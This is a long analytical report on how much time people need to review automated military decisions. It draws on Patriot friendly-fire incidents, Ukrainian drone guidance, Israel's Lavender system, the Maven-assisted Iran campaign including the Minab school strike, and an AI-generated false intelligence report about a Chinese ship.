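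A better test could use existing technology. Organisers could give the same problems to people alone, to the software alone, and to people reviewing the software's plans with one, five or 15 minutes for each. They could plant mistakes, such as the infrared missile under cloud, then count how many bad plans reviewers caught and how many good ones they rejected. Judges could score the plans without knowing where they came from. If five-minute reviews caught nearly as many mistakes as 15-minute ones, the Air Force could save ten minutes per plan and lose little control.

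The Air Force may already have some of the data needed to work out how long its battle managers took to decide. In DASH 2, its researchers recorded operators' performance and workload. In July 2026, the laboratory's software measured how each trial progressed, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to operators and developers as they worked. The Air Force could calculate decision times if those records include when each plan appeared and when someone accepted it.

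## The record of weapons that leave seconds to decide

A staff that takes 19 minutes to draw up a plan can usually spare a few more to check it, but a crew under missile attack can't. Armies have used automatic air defences for decades, so there is a combat record of what people do when they have a minute or less to decide. These systems have made interceptions that no crew could have managed by hand, but in 2003 American Patriot batteries killed three airmen by mistake.

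### How many seconds a defender has

Because the earth curves, a ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The maximum detection distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 km away.

The crew can't spend the missile's whole flight deciding. The radar needs time to establish a track, the launcher needs time to fire, and the interceptor has to fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance. What remains is

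time to decide = (detection range − intercept distance) / missile speed − tracking time − launch time − interceptor's flight time.

The table assumes that the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. These figures and the times for tracking and launch are illustrative.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection until it is 5 km away | 77 seconds | 26 seconds |
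| Tracking | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Launch | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Left for a decision | 57 seconds | 6 seconds |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time for a decision by 90%, because the other steps take as long as before. If the crew plans the first interception 15 km out to leave time for a second shot, it has 13 seconds to decide when facing the slower missile. With the faster one, the first interceptor couldn't reach that point in time even if the crew decided instantly.

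Better sensors help far more than faster reviewers. If an aircraft overhead spots the faster missile at 100 km, the six seconds become 86.

Ballistic missiles arrive from high above the horizon, but they fly much faster. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Iraq's Al Samoud missile had a flight time of three to four minutes and its Al Hussein six to seven. These times run from launch to impact, so a crew that waits for its own radar to find the missile has less time to respond.

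### Why air defences have an automatic mode

The Patriot system has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that the steps in intercepting a ballistic missile are too complex and too quick for a person to approve one by one.

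In automatic mode, people make most of the important decisions before any missile appears. They choose the mode, write the rules for firing, and set the speeds, courses and other features the software uses to distinguish a missile from an aircraft. Pentagon policy allows this kind of supervised autonomy for urgent defence, including against attacks by many missiles at once.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else at that height to hit by mistake, and commanders would have accepted very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it. According to Hawley, the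 Army then gave operators less training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

Patriot's automation did its main job in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

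### One minute over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

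The battery crew lacked information that could have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have tried a second, simpler identification code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The ministry calls the battery "autonomous" because of this isolation; the word doesn't refer to automatic firing.

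The software's criteria covered every kind of anti-radiation missile in the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited to fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. So a short delay would probably have improved accuracy even if nobody had used the time to think. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

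Accounts differ on how automatic the engagement was. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a person made the decision, but the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". The difference may have mattered little in practice, because Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and this crew had learned to recognise threats but had little practice at identifying false alarms.

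### A second look that fired the missile

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check before it fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the nonexistent missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

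The commanders had added a human check, but the order to get ready also gave permission to fire. Nothing could happen without that order, so a person was formally in the loop, but the officer didn't decide to shoot. More time before the order would have helped only if the officer had used it to find out what the order would do.

An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the evidence that the track was false was much clearer to investigators afterwards than it had been to the crew.

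### Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot shot down two of them, or roughly one in every 20,500. Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that these two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 American Patriot engagements. The share was that high because there were so few enemy missiles. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each aircraft can make friendly aircraft a large share of the engagements.

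An 18% error rate might still be tolerable if the alternative is much worse. The MIT slides estimate that failing to launch could cost thousands of lives, while hitting a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, a crew should fire whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds about 1%. That reasoning suits a ballistic missile that may carry a chemical warhead, but it suits the Tornado case much less well, because an anti-radiation missile would have threatened the battery and not a city. It also assumes that the crew must either fire or hold fire immediately, when they may be able to wait ten seconds and look again.

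Army exercises had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, according to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. Years later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The early warning makes his explanation more convincing than one worked out only after the accidents, though this account of the warning is his own.

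### What changed after the shootdowns

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before the crew can get approval. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. The Air Force still controlled Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

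The Army briefing recommended manual operation, safe areas for friendly aircraft and better communications, so that no battery would have to work alone. The Defense Science Board also wanted more control for operators, along with safe return corridors and repairs to the encrypted identification system, which had performed very poorly. Corridors and reliable identification reduce the number of friendly aircraft that the crew could mistake for missiles, without taking any of the crew's time during an attack.

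Training proved harder to change. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that crews had practised fixed drills and had little experience of judging doubtful cases. The Army later added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. According to Hawley, operators in later tests still made the same kinds of mistake, especially when events departed from the script.

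Hawley would keep automatic mode because he thinks people would be overwhelmed if they had to approve every shot against a large missile attack. He thinks a crew that trusts the machine too little can also get people killed, so he wants crews who know from experience when to trust it. He doubts that people can watch a reliable machine for hours and then step in correctly within a minute.

### When people misread correct data

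People can also make the mistake themselves. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors in the control room told the captain that it was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

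The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He had a little under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, several times as long as the crew in Kuwait had. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the machine's readings more, but trusting them less might have spared the Tornado, so a general instruction to trust or distrust the machine would have prevented only one of the two accidents.

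In 2003 an American F-16 pilot also made the reverse of the Patriot mistake by attacking a Patriot battery. He was south of Najaf when he noticed that a ground radar had locked onto him, and he destroyed it with a radar-seeking missile. Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot did the right thing, since he may have taken the battery for an Iraqi one.

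Such errors have continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. The jet came from the carrier the cruiser was escorting. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Accident investigations can provide evidence that laboratory experiments can't. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from the people involved, who believed they were about to die. But investigators rarely look as closely at correct decisions. Nobody has published a count of the friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified but a crew spared, or of the real missiles that a crew nearly let through by hesitating. Without those counts, the record can't show how often human review helped. The 2003 war also provides no comparison between similar crews in automatic and semi-automatic mode, so it can't show how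 many lives would have been saved or lost in either mode.

### Drones that finish their own attack

In Ukraine, the machine often takes over after a person has chosen the target. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Jammers around valuable equipment cut the radio link within about 200 to 300 metres, as the drone makes its final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

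CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes a drone guidance module called VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and activates the lock. The module then tracks the target and steers the drone into it without further input. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank, but the drone will continue to the target if jamming cuts the link.

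The pilot has to find the target before attacking it anyway, so choosing it adds little or no delay. Software is also better suited to steering. Pilots told CSIS that the signal can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck at 50 km/h moves about 28 to 42 metres in that time. This is good evidence that a person can select a target and a machine can carry out the attack without losing much speed.

The pilot's control ends before impact, though. Drones in combat can now lock on from an average of about 1 km, up from 300 metres. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover that kilometre. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

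It also matters whether a drone that loses sight of the truck its pilot chose will search for another object that looks like a truck, rather than only hold a lock on the original. Experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe drones that an operator guides to an area, where the drones find and identify the target themselves. One expert warns that a drone flying 200 km alone could make an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. The same hardware may serve for both holding a lock and searching. CSIS describes a module called ZIR that detects targets automatically, and its maker hopes to develop it into a system that finds and attacks targets without a pilot.

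Pilots can learn to use automatic guidance in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. Hawley found that automation often increases the training people need. These findings can both be right, because automatic guidance replaces skill at flying but not skill at recognising what is on the screen. A short course may produce a pilot who can hit almost any truck but can't reliably tell which side it belongs to.

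### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

CSIS reports that automatic guidance raises the share of drone attacks that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures in interviews, but CSIS doesn't describe a trial that measured both rates under the same conditions. Some of the companies it interviewed sell guidance modules, so they have a reason to favour high figures.

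The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times, although its own figures imply 3.5 to eight times. It also reports that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30–50% of the time by hand, so guidance would multiply their hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran, described his six months on an attack-drone team in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). He put the success rate at about 20–30%, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*.

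Jajcay's drones also failed because parts broke or the weather was bad, and better steering at the end of the flight can't fix either problem. It therefore matters which flights people count when they compare success rates. Suppose pilots launch 100 manually steered drones, 50 get within sight of a target and 15 hit it. The success rate is 15% of all launches but 30% of the drones that got within sight of a target. If 50 guided drones got that close and 75% of them hit, 100 launches would produce about 38 hits. That is two and a half times as many, but comparing 75% with 15% would make it look like a fivefold increase.

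A hit is also a fairly loose standard. Operators told CSIS that the drone will probably strike a tank or trench somewhere, but not necessarily where it would do the most damage. None of these rates measures whether the pilot chose the right target, because the guidance is counted as successful even when the drone hits the wrong vehicle.

Ukraine's defence ministry has since run large trials with fixed conditions, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres and pick out a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. Trials like these could measure the gain in accuracy if pilots also flew the same course by hand. The tenfold increase in AI-guided strikes during 2026 suggests that Ukrainian units find the technology useful, but it doesn't show how much the technology improves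 accuracy.

### Twelve thousand targets a week

People who check targets for the whole front may not have time to look at each one, as a pilot who picks a single truck does. According to The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine, an AI system called Avengers analyses drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide which ones deserve scarce ammunition. The article asks when this validation stops being real, with exhausted analysts approving whatever the software proposes.

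Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If each check takes two minutes, the work comes to 400 hours a week, which four reviewers on duty at all times could do while staying busy no more than 70% of the time. With ten-minute checks, the same limit would require 17. An army could find that many people, though it wouldn't be easy for Ukraine's, whose front-line units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they should, according to the article. The article presents Ukraine as evidence that human oversight is eroding in practice, but it gives no figures for how many people review the targets, how long they take or how often they refuse one. Such erosion is plausible, but the article doesn't show that it has happened in Ukraine.

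Ukraine no longer requires a person to approve each interception by some defensive weapons. Its Octopus interceptor drone, for example, detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without that approval. The article argues that approving every interception during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire under rules people set beforehand. This argument is consistent with how little time a fast missile leaves for a decision.

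How safe it is to let air defenses fire without approval depends on what else is in the air. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in ground combat, describes the sky as less cluttered and more predictable than a city street. But during the 2003 Iraq war it was full of friendly aircraft, and Patriot batteries shot down two of them. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, so an interceptor that fires without approval has to distinguish Ukrainian drones from Russian ones.

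## The record of AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

An air force's commanders mostly set the pace when they work through a list of people and buildings to bomb, whereas a ship's crew has only seconds to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. AI helped make such target lists in Israel's war in Gaza and in the American campaign against Iran. In both cases, most of what outsiders know about how people checked the targets comes from anonymous officers and officials.

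### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there, with his family inside.

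One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The armed groups have no women fighters, so a woman on the list was clearly a mistake. The check caught almost no other mistakes. According to the officers, Lavender also marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. Any man in these groups would have passed the check.

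The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on a sample of several hundred targets that intelligence staff checked by hand about two weeks into the war. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. But the error rate depends on the score needed to count someone as a militant, and the officers said this threshold kept changing, so the sample can't establish the rate for the whole war.

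Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above for more targets, and the time limit seems to have come from that pressure rather than from anything Hamas did. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Fifty officers working 12-hour days could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in three weeks.

Reviewing the same file for longer wouldn't have caught every mistake, because a file may not show that a phone has changed hands. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that before the war, the Israeli army required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that it cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the Post that some of his colleagues didn't get even one. If this is right, the army reduced the information behind each approval as well as the time spent on it.

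The officers also described bombing houses after the target had left, because time had passed since the alert and nobody checked again just before the strike. Only a quick check at that point could have told them whether he was still at home, however long they had spent establishing his identity earlier.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. About a week after Abraham's article, The Guardian described a 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He said a machine-learning tool used in the 2021 fighting started from known Hamas members, looked for people who resembled them, and ranked the results. He added that people made the final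 decisions.

The talk undercuts the denial that Israel uses AI to predict who is a militant, at least for 2021, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results in 2023. Human Rights Watch warned in September 2024 that Lavender and three other Israeli tools may rely on faulty data. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate, though others also described their approval as a rubber stamp. The military doesn't appear to have published review times that would confirm or refute that figure.

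### What Maven did in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the 18th Airborne Corps had developed through exercises. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single picture. It helped staff pick targets, find the unit best placed to hit each one, and choose the weapon and the route. After a strike, it could go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

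Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, and accounts differ on how much it did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but didn't directly create targets. According to Air Force Times, it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, a military lawyer could begin her review with an argument for the strike already written. It isn't known whether lawyers relied on these drafts.

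Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. He said in March that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, while people still made the final decisions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also describes people having final authority over what to attack and when. This supports the claim that AI assisted human decision-makers. Cooper was describing the time taken to sift data, and he didn't say how long people took to decide.

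Centcom used the time it saved to strike more targets rather than to conduct longer reviews. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Cooper described as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. After 38 days, they had hit more than 13,000. The White House claimed that all were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that news organisations documented the destruction of civilian facilities. An error rate of 1% across 13,000 targets would mean 130 mistaken targets.

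It's also unclear what the extra speed achieved. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A slower campaign might have gone no better. But an army that wants to justify short reviews because they let it hit more targets has to show that hitting those targets helped, and the war so far gives little evidence that it did.

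### Where the 86 seconds comes from

Summers's figure of 86 seconds per decision is actually the average time between targets struck on the first day. It equals the time people had for each decision only if they considered targets one at a time and did no work on them before the strikes began.

They did a lot of work beforehand. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, reports that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in the few days before the war. The targets went through several stages of human review, with intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders among those involved. So many people would hardly have worked on only one target at a time. A better estimate is

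average time per target = number of reviewers × hours each works / number of targets.

The table applies this to 1,000 targets. The numbers of reviewers are invented, and three days is a guess at what "a few days" means.

| Who checks the targets, and when | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One person at a time, during the first 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| One commander, in three 12-hour days beforehand | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
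| Ten reviewers in parallel, in the same three days | 21 minutes 36 seconds |
| Fifty reviewers in parallel, in the same three days | 1 hour 48 minutes |

Dividing time by strikes also gives odd results for the rest of the campaign. The Pentagon's figure of 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours works out at 173 seconds per target, and 13,000 in 38 days works out at 253 seconds. The result rises whenever the bombing slows down, whatever the reviewers are doing, so it doesn't show that they were taking three times as long by the fifth week.

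The best-known figure, 86 seconds, is therefore a poor estimate of how long people spent on each target, but the checks may still have been inadequate. Fifty analysts can divide a list between them, but a commander who personally approves every target has 130 seconds for each, according to the table, which isn't much more than 86. If she approved the list as a whole, she would depend on earlier reviewers' findings. Berliner Zeitung also reports that staff were under time pressure, having to do in days what had previously taken weeks or months.

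### How a school stayed on the target list

About an hour after the bombing began, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in full by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. According to Straight Arrow News, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children.

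The error that led to the strike was years old. In 2013, satellite images showed the school building inside a military compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

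In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached military commanders, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. Others reviewed the building several more times over the next few years, but nobody updated the database. A former defence official quoted in AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment'* explained that a site in the database may not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it. The school was reviewed more often than that but stayed on the target list.

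The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter data by hand. Congress's auditors reported in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, MIDB is still the main source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which identify places that forces must not attack. An officer who checked the no-strike list for the school would therefore have been relying on the same outdated records.

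In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left staff less time to finish the target list. According to a Straight Arrow News summary of a July CNN report, three sources said the targeting systems had carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Senior commanders approved some strikes that relied on those records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so out of "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

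Staff loaded the site into Maven with the other candidates, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they did.

In earlier campaigns, civilian-harm specialists might have checked the site. They map where civilians are around a target, estimate their numbers, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Their review isn't compulsory, but it had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90% across the Pentagon. Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one, and NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* also found only one such specialist there. None of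 them reviewed Minab before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had left the team out.

### What officials and Palantir dispute

These accounts of the inquiry come mostly from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon hasn't published its findings. According to Egypt Independent, a general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted a first version in April, which Centcom has held since. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon still hadn't given a cause for the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

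A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of finishing it. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. If the bill passes with that wording, the Pentagon could delay the deadline by not declaring the report finished.

Officials have also disagreed about the role of AI. In March, officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and blamed human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who also blamed people. Centcom wouldn't say whether AI had played any part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials from the inquiry later told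 Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on AI.

Both explanations can be right, because people entered the site as a military facility and failed to correct the record, and other people later trusted software to notice the mistake. The New Indian Express points out that nothing reported so far shows that AI chose the school by itself. Outdated records have also caused such mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after officials picked the wrong building and found nothing in their databases identifying it as an embassy.

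A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company has no responsibility for the data its software draws on or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also said that users often believe such tools do something different from what the contract says. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

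It also isn't clear who saw the warnings. CNN's sources described commanders who knew that records were old and went ahead, while Bloomberg's described staff who expected the software to flag old records. The two accounts may concern different people, but they suggest different remedies. If a commander read a warning about Minab and approved the strike anyway, she had the information she needed and chose speed. Better links between the systems might have been enough if the warning stayed in a database while she looked only at Maven's screen.

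In September, United Nations investigators reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report, and an American official repeated that the United States doesn't target civilians.

### Whether more time would have saved the school

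The school was a fixed site, so Centcom could have moved it to the second day's list to check its outdated record. That would have removed one target out of 1,000 from the first day and could have left the rest of the assault on schedule. Surprise may have been a good reason to strike many places at once, especially if leaders or missile launchers were about to move, but it is a much weaker reason to include a building with an outdated record.

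Whether a longer review would have helped depends on what the imagery showed. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery, and NDTV adds that it didn't show the school. But seven years before the strike was early 2019, and commercial images had already shown the football pitch and painted walls in 2018. The military's image may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these features. In either case, an analyst could have studied it for hours and still approved the strike. If the pitch was visible but nobody recognised it, ten more minutes of review might have been enough to catch the mistake.

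A recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019 would have been enough to reveal the error, while a longer look at the old image might not have been. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target data with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging mismatches for a person to examine. This would add very little time to each strike.

A review by the civilian-harm team would have taken longer, but the cuts made it impractical. If checking a target takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets take 500 hours. Ten people working 12-hour days would need just over four days, roughly the time Centcom had. One person would need about six weeks. Bloomberg's sources couldn't say whether the team would have questioned the site. A quick look at the official record would only have repeated the error.

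Keeping the database up to date also takes time, but people can do this work before a war begins. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old target records with new satellite images and other intelligence, which took more than a year. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also recalled that, as early as 2017, he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

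Even ample time may not be enough to correct a mistaken belief. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians. The military had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber and took his ordinary errands as further evidence against him. In Minab, by contrast, evidence that would have corrected the mistake already existed, but the people approving the target apparently never saw it.

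### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the Iran war, a closer check came just in time. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring after a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that a Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed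 personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

Taking time to check the report can have done little harm, because a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 km in an hour and an aircraft can easily keep it in sight. If the report had been true, the military could have boarded the ship an hour later. Boarding it by mistake could have been disastrous. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, but even a small chance of a clash with China would justify a delay of several hours.

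Extra time helped because officials used it to check the information behind the report. According to The Indian Express, more experienced analysts did this check. Rereading the report would have revealed nothing new about the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other, so commanders had no obvious reason to treat it differently. One sentence stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the same check before any aircraft took off. But Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the government has no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

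The whole story comes from four anonymous sources. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Centcom did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon didn't reply to CNN. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, but nobody has published a count of them. The incident therefore shows that a late check can work, but not how often one does. Other false reports might never have been checked and still be accepted as true.

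## How human corrections improve a system through data and retraining

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship corrected one false report but didn't change the chatbot, which could have made the same mistake about another ship the next day. Human review improves a system over time only if corrections reach the data or the model that later decisions depend on.

### Outputs, records and models

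Suppose software marks a school bus as a missile launcher and an officer rejects the mark. Her correction takes effect at once and adds no delay beyond her review, but it changes only one output, so it protects only that bus on that day.

If she also enters the bus in a shared database, everyone who consults it benefits. Typing the entry may take a minute, but how soon it helps anyone else depends on how the databases connect. The 2019 note about the school in Minab never reached the official database. A corrected record also covers only what it lists, so the software may well mark another school bus the next morning.

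Preventing that means changing the model, usually by retraining it. In the few military projects with published update times, an update has taken from less than a day to six months.

Some software can be corrected without retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a method for industrial inspection in which software compares each item with a stored memory of what normal ones look like. When the software misjudges an item, a quality engineer can edit the memory, which changes later results. This is civilian work, and the method applies only to software that relies on such a memory.

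### From a wrong label to a new model

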